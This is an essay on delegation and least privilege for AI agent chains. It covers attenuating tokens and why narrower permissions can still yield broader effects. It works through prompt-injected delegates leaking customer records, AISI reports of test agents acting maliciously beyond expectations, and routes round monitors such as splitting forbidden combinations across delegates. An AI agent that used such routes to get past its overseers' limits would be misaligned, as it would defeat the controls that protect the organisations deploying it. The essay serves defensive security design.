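# Why Narrower Permissions Can Still Produce Broader Effects

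## Permission, delegation and effect

In computer security, delegation means that one party, the *parent*, gives another, the *delegate*, a task and some of the permissions the task needs. The delegate may be a person, a program or an AI agent, which is a program built around a language model that calls tools such as a file reader or an email sender. System owners commonly give the delegate only some of the parent's permissions, and they expect a delegate with fewer permissions to be able to do less.

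The expectation that narrower permissions will have narrower effects is often correct and sometimes badly wrong. A permission covers an act on an object, such as writing to a file, but the owner cares about outcomes, such as strangers getting customer records or money disappearing from an account. Those outcomes also depend on what other programs and people do with the file, which the permission does not cover.

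### The access matrix and least privilege

The usual way to record permissions is in a table called the *access matrix*, which Lampson (1971) set out in *Protection* as a common model for the many protection schemes of the day. Each row represents a *subject*, a program or user with its own powers (Lampson called it a "domain"). Each column represents an object, which may be a file, a terminal, a process or another subject. The cell A[i, j] lists what subject i may do to object j, such as "read", "write" or "wakeup". An empty cell means no access.

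A *permission* is one entry in one cell. It entitles a party, under the system's rules, to perform a given act on a given object directly. A party's *permission set* is its whole row at a given moment. Because most cells are empty, real systems do not store the whole table. Some store each row with its subject as a list of *capabilities*, which are unforgeable tickets that each name an object and prove the holder's right to use it. Others store each column with its object as an *access control list*.

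A parent delegates by adding entries to another subject's row, so the table needs rules about who may change it. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of an object may add any entry in that object's column. A subject that merely holds an entry may copy it to another row only if the entry carries a *copy flag*. By withholding the flag, a parent can keep an undebugged subordinate program from giving its access away. Lampson noticed that, under these rules, a parent still cannot stop its subordinate from cooperating with a third, independent subject, "for example, from cheating on a test", because the third subject can add entries to the subordinate's row without asking the parent. He proposed a further right, "augment", which any subject would need before adding to a row. This would let the parent block those entries, but it would not stop the third subject from sending the subordinate the answers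 in a message.

Under the principle of *least privilege*, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in the course notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use an airline as an example in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The airline might withhold the printed list from the reservation agent so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

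Saltzer and Schroeder saw that a user's current permissions do not settle what that user may later be able to do. To answer "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", one checks O'Hara's permissions for X, then whether O'Hara can change them, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. These checks cover only permissions, so they miss a colleague who reads X and tells O'Hara what is in it. Aware of this kind of danger, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who attend only to the protection mechanisms, especially ones that nobody could defeat even in principle, may trust the whole system more than it deserves.

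### Attenuation and agent tokens

Least privilege concerns which permissions a party should hold, while *attenuation* limits which ones it may pass on. Under attenuation, a parent can give a delegate only permissions that it holds itself. Naftaly Minsky made this rule the subject of a 1978 paper, *The Principle of Attenuation of Privileges and Its Ramifications*, and capability systems depend on it.

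On a single machine, the operating system can keep the table and enforce the rule. This is harder with AI agents, because one agent splits a request into pieces and hands them to other agents, possibly at other companies, which split them again. Reece (2026) observes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume a single zone of trust and a small number of hops. Several engineers proposed in 2026 to put the permissions, or at least a record of who delegated to whom, into a signed token that travels with the task. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, proposes including the delegation record. These proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes Internet standards. Drafts expire after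 six months and are not binding.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) presents the most detailed design. It extends OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one app access to an account held with another. In the paper's worked example, the first token in the chain (the root) permits a file reader limited to two quarterly reports and an index search with no restriction on its arguments. The token lasts an hour and can be delegated three more times. Two minutes later, its holder derives a child token for a delegate. The child permits the file reader on the third-quarter report only, leaves out the search, and expires after thirty minutes.

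To make the child, the holder picks some of its own tools, tightens the limits on their arguments, sets an expiry no later than its own and raises a depth counter by one. It then writes in the delegate's public key and a hash of the parent token (a short fingerprint of its exact contents), and signs the result with its own private key. No central server takes part. If C(T) is the set of all pairs of tool and arguments that token T permits, the rule is

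C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

The set of possible arguments is usually infinite, so the checking program verifies this by comparing the limits instead of listing pairs. A numerical range may only shrink, and a list of allowed values may only lose members. A list of forbidden values may only gain members, because removing a prohibition would allow more. The March version of the draft also allowed free-form logical conditions, so Niyikiza had to guard against a child that adds "or" and a clause of its own to the parent's condition, which makes the condition longer but allows more. The June version's rules do not include these expressions.

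The program that guards the tool, the *enforcement point*, then checks the whole chain. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, reduces the job to eight steps and refuses the request at the first failure:

1. Verify every signature, the root token's against a key the enforcement point already trusts.
2. Recompute the hash of each parent token and compare it with the one in its child.
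3. Check the depth counters against the limit in the root token.
4. Compare each token's permissions with its parent's, and refuse if any are wider.
5. Check that every token is still in date and that none outlives its parent.
6. Demand proof that the presenter holds the private key belonging to the last token.
7. Look for the tokens in a stored list of revocations.
8. Check the requested act against the last token.

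The fourth step, the comparison, ensures that a child's permissions are no wider than its parent's. The parent's holder signs the child and could sign one that is too wide, and the signature would still be valid. Only the comparison would reveal the problem, which is why *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also requires the verifier to check every link, not just the last.

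This is a strong guarantee about permissions, but it has limits. Deriving a child token leaves the parent token valid and its permissions unchanged. On the mailing list where Niyikiza posted the draft, a reviewer who signs as Neil asked what would prevent an agent further down the chain from replaying a parent token. Asor addresses the same concern with short lifetimes, tokens that are useless without the holder's key, and early revocation. The format does not limit how many children one parent may create, and Niyikiza says explicitly that the token does not govern which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often.

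Asor also writes that a child "cannot be induced" to exercise authority the parent lacked, even by *prompt injection*, which is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This follows from the fourth step if "authority" means the permission set, but if it means what the child can bring about in the world, none of the eight steps covers it.

### Permissions and authority

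*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's *permissions* determine what it may do to objects it can access directly. Its *authority* covers the effects it may cause, whether directly by permission or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs.

In their example, Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, the file in which Unix systems list user accounts. Bob does not, but Alice is allowed to send him messages, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, through what earlier writers called de facto transfer. His authority depends partly on entries in the table (Alice's right to read the file and her right to send Bob messages) and partly on Alice actually forwarding the text, which the table does not record. If she stops, Bob can no longer learn the file's contents from her, even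 though the table is unchanged.

Miller and Shapiro note that permission depends on the frame of reference, while authority, the ability to make something happen, does not. A frame of reference is the line an analyst draws between the base system, which makes the rules, and the programs that run under them. If the analyst treats the operating system as the base, a database server has permission to read a file on disk, but its customers do not. They have authority to get the data only because the server answers their queries. If the analyst counts the server as part of the base, the same customers have permission to query a table. Their authority is unchanged because they can get the same data in both frames.

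They then apply the distinction to two Unix commands that do the same job. Both copy the contents of one file into another:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes cp two strings that name files. cp has to look up the files itself, and since the user could have typed any name, it must be able to read and write anything the user can. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes cat two *file descriptors*, numbered handles to open files, which are all cat needs. An ordinary Unix system still runs cat with the user's full powers, although cat, unlike cp, could work without them. Miller and Shapiro use Solitaire to show how far a program's powers can exceed its needs. The game needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but it can read the player's email and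 sell the interesting parts.

How small a permission set can be therefore depends on how the parent identifies the objects, as well as on the task. The agent tokens use this principle, since a token that names one report limits an agent roughly as a file descriptor limits cat. But the descriptors limit only what cat can access directly. If another program later reads bar.txt and acts on it, cat's writing has further effects, even though cat held only the same two descriptors. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether least privilege was meant as least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous.

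"Authority" is an awkward name for the wider notion because it already has other meanings. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, it means what the company lets an employee do. Niyikiza and Asor use it for the contents of a token, which are permissions. Miller and Shapiro restrict it to overt causes. Because they examine models and not real machines, they set aside *side channels*, which are ways of learning or signalling something that the permission system does not list or check. *Reach* has fewer competing meanings. A party's reach is every outcome it can bring about, directly or through others, by any route.

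### A delegate that can publish but not send

A company runs an assistant agent that may read customer records, read and write a shared folder, and send email to outsiders. Someone asks the assistant for a summary of the week's complaints, and the assistant passes the job to a delegate that may only read the records and write to the folder. Some time earlier, and for unrelated reasons, a colleague had set up a program that copies the folder to the company's public website each night. The access matrix looks like this:

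| | Customer records | Shared folder | Outside email | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (parent) | read | read, write | send | none |
| Delegate | read | write | none | none |
| Copying program | none | read | none | write |

The delegate can make customer records public, even though its row gives it no email or website access and so suggests that it can send nothing out of the company. If it writes the records into the folder in the afternoon, they are public by morning. This requires no software bug or stolen key. If a token carried the delegate's row, the chain would pass all of Asor's checks, and so would the two calls, one to read the records and one to write the file. The leak doesn't require malice either, since a careless delegate that saves its working notes, names and addresses included, causes the same leak as one compromised by a prompt injection.

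Switching off the copying program leaves the delegate's row unchanged but reduces what the delegate can affect. Whether publishing counts as one of the delegate's permissions depends on the frame, as Miller and Shapiro would expect, but while the program runs, the customers' addresses become public either way. An analyst who counts the program as part of the base system could fairly describe the delegate's entry for the folder as "write to the website, with up to a day's delay".

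The leak also falls outside the *authorisation*, which is what the person who delegated the task intended to allow. Here, that was a summary in a folder. Permissions usually allow more than the person intended, so a delegate can exceed the authorisation while staying within the permissions.

The delegate can therefore do more than its permission list suggests, but nothing that the assistant could not already do. The assistant can read the same records, write to the same folder and wait for the same nightly copy, or simply email the records out. People confuse exceeding the list with exceeding the parent's abilities, but the nightly copying program shows only that a permission list can mislead its readers. It does not show that a delegate can achieve something its parent could not, so it does not refute the usual defence of attenuation, that a subset of the parent's permissions can yield only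 a subset of the parent's effects.

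## The argument that fewer permissions mean smaller effects

Attenuation guarantees a relation between two sets of permissions. People who rely on it usually want a relation between two sets of consequences, and they tend to infer this directly from the relation between permissions. Tallam (2026) makes this inference explicitly in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. Tallam applies attenuation along a delegation chain, so that the last agent may use only capabilities that every earlier party also held, and infers that this "bounds the blast radius of any compromised delegation". *Blast radius* is engineers' slang for the damage that one compromised component can do. The inference therefore needs an argument that connects limits on permissions to limits on effects.

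### The argument and its premises

Let P be the parent's permission set and D the delegate's, with D ⊆ P. Call any finite sequence of permitted acts a plan. Every act in a plan over D also belongs to P, so the parent may carry out any plan that the delegate may. Let f(σ) be the outcome that follows when someone carries out plan σ from the present situation. The delegate's reach is the set of all f(σ) for plans over D, the parent's reach is the same for plans over P, and therefore

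Reach(D) ⊆ Reach(P).

The argument also applies to plans with branches, such as "if the folder is full, delete the oldest file", because any branching plan built from the delegate's permitted acts uses only acts the parent is also permitted to take.

The outcome f(σ) includes whatever other people and programs do in response, so the argument covers effects far from the listed acts, such as the leak through the nightly copying program.

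The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt a premise. Five premises are implicit in the notation. First, plans contain only listed acts. Second, the function f depends on the acts and not on who performs them. Third, the parent may perform any sequence of acts from P, with no limit on combinations or totals. Fourth, D belongs to one delegate. Fifth, an outcome counts as within reach if some plan leads to it, even if nobody could find that plan.

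| Premise | Counterexample | Can a delegate then do what its parent could not? |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers every way of affecting the world. | A delegate with no permission to send anything signals to an outsider by replying quickly for 1 and slowly for 0. | Only if the parent cannot use the same channel |
| The world responds to the act and not to who performs it. | The publishing program accepts files only from the delegate's account. | Yes |
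| Limits on combinations and totals pass to the delegate. | The parent may read customer records or email outsiders on any one day, but not both, and the delegate receives both permissions without the rule. | Yes |
| Delegates count one at a time. | A payment needs approval from two accounts, and a parent with one account creates two delegates that each approve it. | Not one alone, but two together |
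| The parent could find and carry out whatever the delegate does. | Both may turn the dial of a safe, but only the delegate knows the code. | In practice, though not in principle |

If a parent and its delegate can both send a timing signal, the permission list is misleading for both, but the delegate gains no advantage. The signal undermines the comparison only when the delegate has a channel that the parent lacks, perhaps because the delegate shares a machine with an outsider's program. The account check and the dropped rule are stronger objections, because either one lets a single delegate produce an outcome that its parent could not, even though all its permissions came from that parent.

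The two approvals are a simple example of how agents can achieve more together than alone. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) describes a system in which two agents vote on the next step. The system takes a default step unless both vote for the alternative, so the pair has a strategy for getting the alternative but neither agent has one alone. In the paper's logic, a coalition can always achieve at least as much as any smaller coalition inside it. Adding a delegate therefore never reduces what the delegates can do together, however few permissions the new one has.

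The relation D ⊆ P also describes a single moment, and permission sets change. For this reason, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) separates current permission from eventual permission. The argument still holds after later grants if whoever gives the delegate a new permission would give it to the parent on the same request. Lampson's rules don't ensure this, because a third subject can add an entry to the delegate's row and refuse to add the same one to the parent's.

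### The parent who gives orders

One might reply that the parent can do all these things too, by telling the delegate to do them. Reach includes what a party brings about through others, so an assistant that can order its delegate to publish a file has publishing within its reach, regardless of the account check. The same goes for the safe. On this view, a delegate's reach can never exceed that of the parent that commands it.

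The reply is correct as long as the delegate obeys. A delegate that has read a planted instruction may be working for whoever planted it, and then the parent gains nothing by giving it orders. Delegates can also depart from their orders without an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, where an agent's task might be to find a protected piece of data. It kept the agents in virtual machines, apart from its other systems. CyberScoop reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the agents did not break out of their test environment. They still behaved maliciously, "to an extent and severity that we did not anticipate". AISI had set the tasks and supplied the access, so it shared the agents' reach in the sense that it could command them, but this did not protect it against acts it had not ordered.

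The reply also makes the bound uninformative. A system owner wants to use what they already know the parent could do last week to infer what the new delegate might do. If the parent's reach includes everything it could order the delegate to do, the owner has to know the delegate's reach before working out the parent's. The useful comparison is between the delegate and the parent acting without it.

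### Knowing which act to perform

The safe is a standard example in the logic of action. A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) sets out axioms for it that Robert C. Moore published in 1977. Anyone standing at the safe may dial any combination. If the number is the right one, the safe opens, and if it is wrong, a closed safe stays closed. Moore then defines what it is for an agent a to be able to bring about a result α:

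Can(a, α) ≡ ∃c Know(a, Res(Do(a, c), α)).

In words, there is a particular command c such that a knows that doing c will result in α. "There is" must come before "knows" because everybody knows that some number opens the safe, but an agent counts as able to open it only if it knows that entering a particular number will work.

The handout sets an exercise about John, who is at the safe and knows its combination. In every situation compatible with what he knows, he is at the safe and that number is the right one, so dialling it is possible and opens the door. He can therefore open the safe, because there is a command he knows will work. John's employer, standing beside him, has the same permission to turn the dial but doesn't know the combination. She can't rule out that any given number is wrong, so there is no number she knows will open the safe.

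However, she could try every possible number. In Moore's axioms an open safe stays open, so she knows that a command that tries them all will end with the door open. By the definition, then, she can open the safe. John's knowledge lets him open it faster. At ten seconds a try, a four-digit code would take her at most 28 hours, but a twelve-digit code could take over 300,000 years. The parent's ignorance is therefore a minor obstacle if the code is short, but it makes the fifth premise false in practice if the code is long.

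An access matrix does not record differences in what subjects know. In the model that Miller and Shapiro use, access to plain data is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". If Alice can work out which integer she wants, she can have it, even if it is somebody's private key. No entry in her row of the matrix grants this access, so deleting entries does not remove it. A subject whose permissions are a subset of another's may therefore still know a key that gives access to far more.

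Naumov and Tao distinguish three claims that "can" might express, namely that a strategy for reaching a goal exists, that the agent knows one exists, and that the agent knows how to reach the goal. Suppose a traveller reaches a fork where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. A strategy for reaching prosperity exists, and she knows that it does, but she doesn't know how to reach prosperity because she can't tell which road to take. For know-how, Naumov and Tao require one strategy that works in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) points out that rival logics use the same test. If the left-hand road led to prosperity in both situations the traveller couldn't tell apart, she would pass the test without knowing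 which situation she was in.

Another example holds power constant and varies only knowledge. Three agents vote left or right and the majority decides, so any two of them can determine the result. In one situation, the first and second agents cannot tell, even after pooling what they know, whether the good outcome needs two votes for left or two for right. The second and third agents are also unsure which situation they are in, but two votes for right produce the good outcome in both situations they consider possible. Both pairs have the same power over the outcome, but only the second and third agents know how to vote to get the good one.

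The subset argument extends to know-how only if the parent also knows everything relevant that the delegate knows. Suppose the delegate knows how to produce some outcome, meaning that a single plan over D works in every situation the delegate cannot rule out. Since D ⊆ P, the parent is permitted to carry out the same plan. If the parent can rule out every situation that the delegate can, the plan works in every situation the parent still considers possible, so the parent also knows how to produce the outcome. This does not follow if the delegate can rule out situations that the parent cannot. Delegation often creates this difference on purpose. For example, a parent may have a delegate read two hundred pages of logs so that the parent does not have to.

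Memory has a similar effect. Naumov and Tao add an earlier turning, where the traveller chooses which version of the fork she will reach. If she remembers her choice, she knows which road to take. If she forgets, she still has a winning strategy but doesn't know which one it is, because an agent in their model knows only what its present state records. A delegate that keeps notes may therefore know how to do things that its forgetful parent does not, even if their permissions are identical.

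The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a related distinction, drawn by the philosopher Alfred Mele, between *simple* and *intentional* ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but an intentional ability requires some control over the result. The employer who happens to dial the right number on her first try had only a simple ability to open the safe. When its other premises hold, subset reasoning bounds simple ability, because it depends only on whether some permitted sequence ends in the outcome. Owners worry mostly about outcomes that a delegate can produce on purpose, or that an attacker can produce through it, so it does little to reassure them that the parent could have produced the same outcome by chance.

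### The same access in abler hands

Strategy logics also idealise agents. Naumov and Tao's system, for example, leaves out skill. In it, an agent knows how to win if one strategy wins in every situation it cannot rule out, even if it could not work that strategy out. A beginner at chess sees the whole board and knows the rules, so he would count as knowing how to win any winnable position.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) is a negotiation test that can give a model progressively more information about the other party. With the most information, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini both had almost no error in their beliefs about the other party, yet their shares of the surplus still differed by a factor of five, so knowledge alone does not explain the gap. Partial information had helped GPT-5 a little and GPT-4o-mini not at all.

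In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in an office marketplace. The agents could post items, make offers and close deals without consulting the people they represented. In two of the four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When Opus sold an item in one of these runs and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price in the market was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. The sums were small and the participants were volunteers from one company, but the design comes close to isolating skill, because the agents had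 identical permissions and the models were assigned at random. The experiment did not compare the agents with the people they represented.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found the same ordering among nine models bargaining over supply contracts. The strongest group achieved 98.9% efficiency and the weakest 91.0%. Efficiency here measures how much value the two sides created together, so the result supports a wider point than Project Deal does. A more skilled delegate can achieve more without taking anything from the other side, and the added effects need not be harmful.

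In computer security the differences are larger. AISI had seven models attack a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no added expertise from the person running the model. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. An access matrix doesn't record a model's quality or token budget, so an owner can greatly increase what a delegate can do in practice by raising either, without changing any entry in the matrix.

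*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which AISI staff gave several models an ordinary researcher's access to a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step path to other users' workloads and data. The underlying flaw was previously unknown and also affected the live platform. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought routine review was unlikely to find it. Every researcher on the platform therefore had enough access to reach colleagues' data without knowing it, and an agent given exactly the same access could have found out how.

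The closest thing to a direct comparison between people and agents is *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, which reused hacking challenges from an earlier RAND study. People in the earlier study gained no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance and almost never solved the harder challenges. The coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance. The people had used the weaker models of 2025, so the comparison mixes the switch from assistant to agent with a year of progress in the models. Which of the two explains the difference matters little for the parent's position, because someone who failed with the assistant and later gave the task to the agent would have had a delegate able to do what they could not.

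The formal result still holds, since any plan over D is also available to the parent. But owners often judge a permission safe because no one who has held it so far has done much with it. That record is evidence about the past holders' skill as well as about the permission, so it is weaker evidence when a more capable delegate replaces them.

### Taking away the brake

Some permissions exist to prevent or repair harm. Withdrawing one of them reduces what the delegate can do but can also make a bad outcome more likely.

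Suppose a parent has permission to write to customer records, read them, and restore earlier versions. It delegates the correction of 1,000 addresses and passes on only the permission to write, because the task is to write. If the delegate gets 2% of the addresses wrong, about twenty wrong addresses will remain. If it could also read its work back and restore the old entry when it found a mistake, and its checks caught nine errors in ten, about two would remain. The narrower permissions therefore lead to more errors, even though they allow no outcome that the broader ones rule out, since a delegate that is allowed to check and undo its work can also choose not to.

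Reach is the set of possible outcomes, while likely harm depends on how probable each outcome is. Deleting a permission removes some outcomes and shifts their probability to those that remain. If the removed outcomes are mostly repairs, the remaining ones are worse on average.

If a delegate intends harm, the owner should focus on the worst outcome its permissions allow. Given the argument's other premises, removing permissions cannot make that outcome worse. A saboteur with permission to restore old data could erase a month of work by restoring last month's version of a database, and permission to read records back lets a compromised delegate copy them. For an honest delegate that makes mistakes, these same two permissions may be the most valuable it has, because they help it find and undo its errors. A narrower permission can sometimes serve both cases. For example, letting the delegate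 restore only entries that it changed itself, and only during the current task, keeps nearly all the benefit and removes most of the opportunity for sabotage.

### Blast Radius Monotonicity

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) offers what looks like a proof of the disputed conclusion. According to its *Blast Radius Monotonicity* theorem, the blast radius never grows from one link of a delegation chain to the next.

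In Muruaga's design, software outside the model holds a scope for each party in the chain. The scope includes a set R of permitted resources, along with permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and a list of forbidden combinations. At each hop the software intersects the permitted sets and adds up the prohibitions. Every resource r also has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Each party pᵢ has a ceiling β_max on the total score it may use up, and a running count β_consumed of how much has gone. The blast radius of pᵢ is then

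BR_max(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) },

the resources that pᵢ may use and can still afford. The theorem states that BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁) at every hop. The proof runs as follows:

1. The software forms R(pᵢ) by intersecting R(pᵢ₋₁) with another set, so R(pᵢ) ⊆ R(pᵢ₋₁).
2. Ceilings may only fall along the chain, so β_max(pᵢ) ≤ β_max(pᵢ₋₁).
3. A delegate inherits its parent's consumption as a minimum, so β_consumed(pᵢ) ≥ β_consumed(pᵢ₋₁). Together with the falling ceiling, this leaves the delegate no more budget than its parent has.
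4. Any resource that fits within a smaller remaining budget fits within a larger one, so the set of affordable resources cannot grow either.
5. Both sets in the delegate's intersection are therefore subsets of the parent's, and so is the intersection. The same reasoning applies at each further hop.

The proof is sound, and the design behind it closes a gap in Niyikiza's tokens. Each delegate inherits bans and budgets along with permissions, so a parent cannot escape a limit by delegating. Muruaga states that narrowing the resources would not be enough, and that the result depends on each delegate inheriting the consumed budget.

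The theorem holds because it defines blast radius, BR_max, as a set of listed resources filtered by a budget, which leaves out outcomes. The complaints example shows the consequence, using Muruaga's illustrative scores of 0.72 for a customer record, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.78 for sending an external email. If the assistant has a ceiling of 2, the delegate gets 1.4, because the default rule multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop. Initially, the assistant's blast radius is {customer records, shared folder, outside email} and the delegate's is {customer records, shared folder}, a proper subset, as the theorem requires. The delegate reads the records, which leaves it 0.68, and writes them to the folder, which uses 0.40. By morning the records are on the website, which is in neither set.

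Here the parent assistant could have caused the same leak by the same route. If the publishing program instead accepted files only from the delegate's account, the delegate could put the records on the company's website, but the assistant, acting alone, could not. The theorem would still hold because no step of its proof involves the publishing program, so the delegate's blast radius would still be smaller.

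The scores partly reflect consequences. By default, 40% of a resource's score depends on how many people or systems it affects, 40% on how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% on how sensitive the data is. But an organisation assigns the scores once, at deployment, and they must be the same for every party in the chain. A shared document scores low partly because it keeps earlier versions. If the parent withholds permission to restore those versions, and nobody else is monitoring the document, a mistake in it becomes harder to reverse, but its score stays at 0.40. If the restoring tool counts as a resource, withholding it even reduces the delegate's blast radius.

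The definition also leaves out the type of action, so a delegate that may only read the customer records has the same BR_max as one that may delete them. Muruaga's software does check the type of action before each call, but Muruaga's own tests give some idea of how much harm can still be done to resources inside the bound. In InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks on agents through planted text, 60.4% of the 510 attacks that do direct harm passed the full set of checks. Each was a single act within the agent's scope.

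## Permitted acts that combine into a forbidden result

Each direct-harm attack that passed Muruaga's checks needed only one act. Stealing customer records usually takes two, reading the records and sending them outside the company. The company may have good reasons to allow both, since its agents read records to answer complaints and send email to reach customers. But an agent with both permissions can also email the records to a stranger. *Composition* means combining separately permitted acts into a result that no single permission covers.

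### Permission for each act and permission for both

*Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1956) outlines a formal system for the logic of permission, prohibition and obligation. If A and B are each permitted, it doesn't follow that doing both is permitted. For example, a person may be free to promise a gift or not, and free to give it or not, but forbidden to promise it and then not give it.

Two acts allow four combinations: both, only A, only B, and neither. In von Wright's system, a rule-maker may permit or forbid each combination independently, as long as at least one remains permitted. A single act is permitted if at least one combination that includes it is permitted. With P for "permitted", ~ for "not" and ∨ for "or",

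PA ≡ P(A & B) ∨ P(A & ~B)

PB ≡ P(A & B) ∨ P(~A & B).

Let A be reading a confidential file and B be emailing an outsider, and suppose the company forbids doing both but nothing else. Each act is still permitted without the other, so PA and PB are both true. P(A & B) is false, which does not contradict either of them.

An access matrix records whether each act is permitted, but not whether a combination of acts is. A full set of rules for n acts would need an entry for each of 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten acts. A system that checks each request separately will let a subject read the file and later send the email, as if permission for each act implied permission for both.

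Von Wright's "and" also has no order, which matters here because an email sent before the agent reads the file can't contain what is in it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives a version for AI agents that covers sequences. A sequence of acts is allowed only if every step is allowed and the whole sequence also meets a separate condition G, which may concern order, separation of duties or accumulated risk. The paper also points out that a supervisor who approves a whole workflow may authorise steps that would be forbidden outside it. Deleting a database, for example, may be acceptable only as the last step of a move that has already copied it elsewhere. A list of permitted single acts can therefore rule out acceptable sequences as well as allow unacceptable ones.

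### Rights amplification

C2 Wiki's *Rights Amplification* describes how, in computer security, bringing two or more authorities into one place creates a new one, much as a hungry person needs both a can of soup and a can-opener to eat. In E, a programming language designed by Mark Miller, programmers do this with pairs of objects called sealers and unsealers. The sealer closes a message in a box that only the matching unsealer can open. A program can store the box or pass it on without the unsealer, but it needs both to read the message. The message may contain capabilities, so a program that opens the box can gain permissions it did not have before.

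Here the designer wants the combination to work, whereas the company whose agent emails out its records does not. A courier program can carry a sealed box without anyone having to trust it with the contents.

If a parent passes both the box and the unsealer to its delegate, the delegate can open only what the parent could already open. But suppose the parent has only the box and passes it to a delegate that already has the unsealer from another employer. The delegate can then read a message that the parent cannot, even though the parent passed on only what it held.

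Agent tokens allow the same thing without sealed boxes. A sales department gives an agent a token to read customer records, and the press office gives the same agent a token to email outsiders. Each token is narrower than the one it came from, so Niyikiza's rule, C(child) ⊆ C(parent), holds for both. The agent can still leak the records, which neither department could do alone. The subset argument doesn't apply, because the agent's combined permissions are not a subset of either department's. The rule compares each token only with its parent, so a verifier that checks each chain will find nothing wrong.

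### Reading a file and then sending a message

A single bit of memory is enough to stop an agent from reading a file and then sending it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the rule "No Send after FileRead" as his first example of a *security automaton*, a small machine that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. This automaton has two states:

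1. It starts in the state "no file read", where the program may send as many messages as it likes.
2. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to "file read" and stays there.
3. In "file read", every step except sending is allowed. If the program tries to send, the automaton stops it.

The rule is stricter than its purpose requires. An agent would break it by reading a complaint and then emailing a caterer about lunch, even though the email leaks nothing. Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can forbid exactly the messages that leak. Whether a message carries information from a file depends on whether the message would have been different if the file had been different, and a monitor observes only what the program actually does. The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that also blocks harmless messages.

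To stop leaks, the rule also needs "Send" to cover every way records can leave. The complaints delegate, for example, could leak records by writing them to the shared folder.

### A bar that stays with the parent

The subset argument fails when a rule against combining two permissions binds only the parent.

Let D and P be the sets of acts permitted to the delegate and its parent, and let G_D and G_P be the conditions that their sequences of acts must meet. Even if D ⊆ P, the delegate's reach stays within the parent's only if every sequence of acts from D that meets G_D also meets G_P. Otherwise, the delegate is allowed to carry out a plan that its parent is not.

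Suppose a company lets its assistant either read customer records or email outsiders in any one session, but not both. The assistant gives a delegate both permissions, limited to one week's records and one outside address. The token chain passes all eight of Asor's checks. If the company's software applies the rule only to the assistant's account, the delegate can read the records and email them to that address. The delegate's permissions are a strict subset of the assistant's, but it can cause a leak that the assistant, acting alone, cannot.

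Passing the rule on to a delegate does not help if the delegate starts with an empty history. The assistant could read the records and paste them into its instructions to the delegate, which then emails them. Neither has broken the rule, because neither has both read the records and sent an email. To prevent this, the system needs to keep one history for the whole task.

Another solution is to build the rule into the permissions. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the *caretaker*, a pattern it traces to Redell in 1974. Instead of direct access to an object, a program gets access to a forwarder, which passes requests on only while a switch is on. Miller uses the pattern to revoke access, but two forwarders with a shared switch, one for reading records and one for sending mail, could also enforce the rule about reading and sending. The first read would turn off sending. An assistant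 that held only these forwarders could give its delegate nothing else, so the rule and its history would apply to anyone who received the permissions. This works only if the company sets it up before the assistant gets direct access to the records or the mail server.

### Separation of duty and the Chinese Wall

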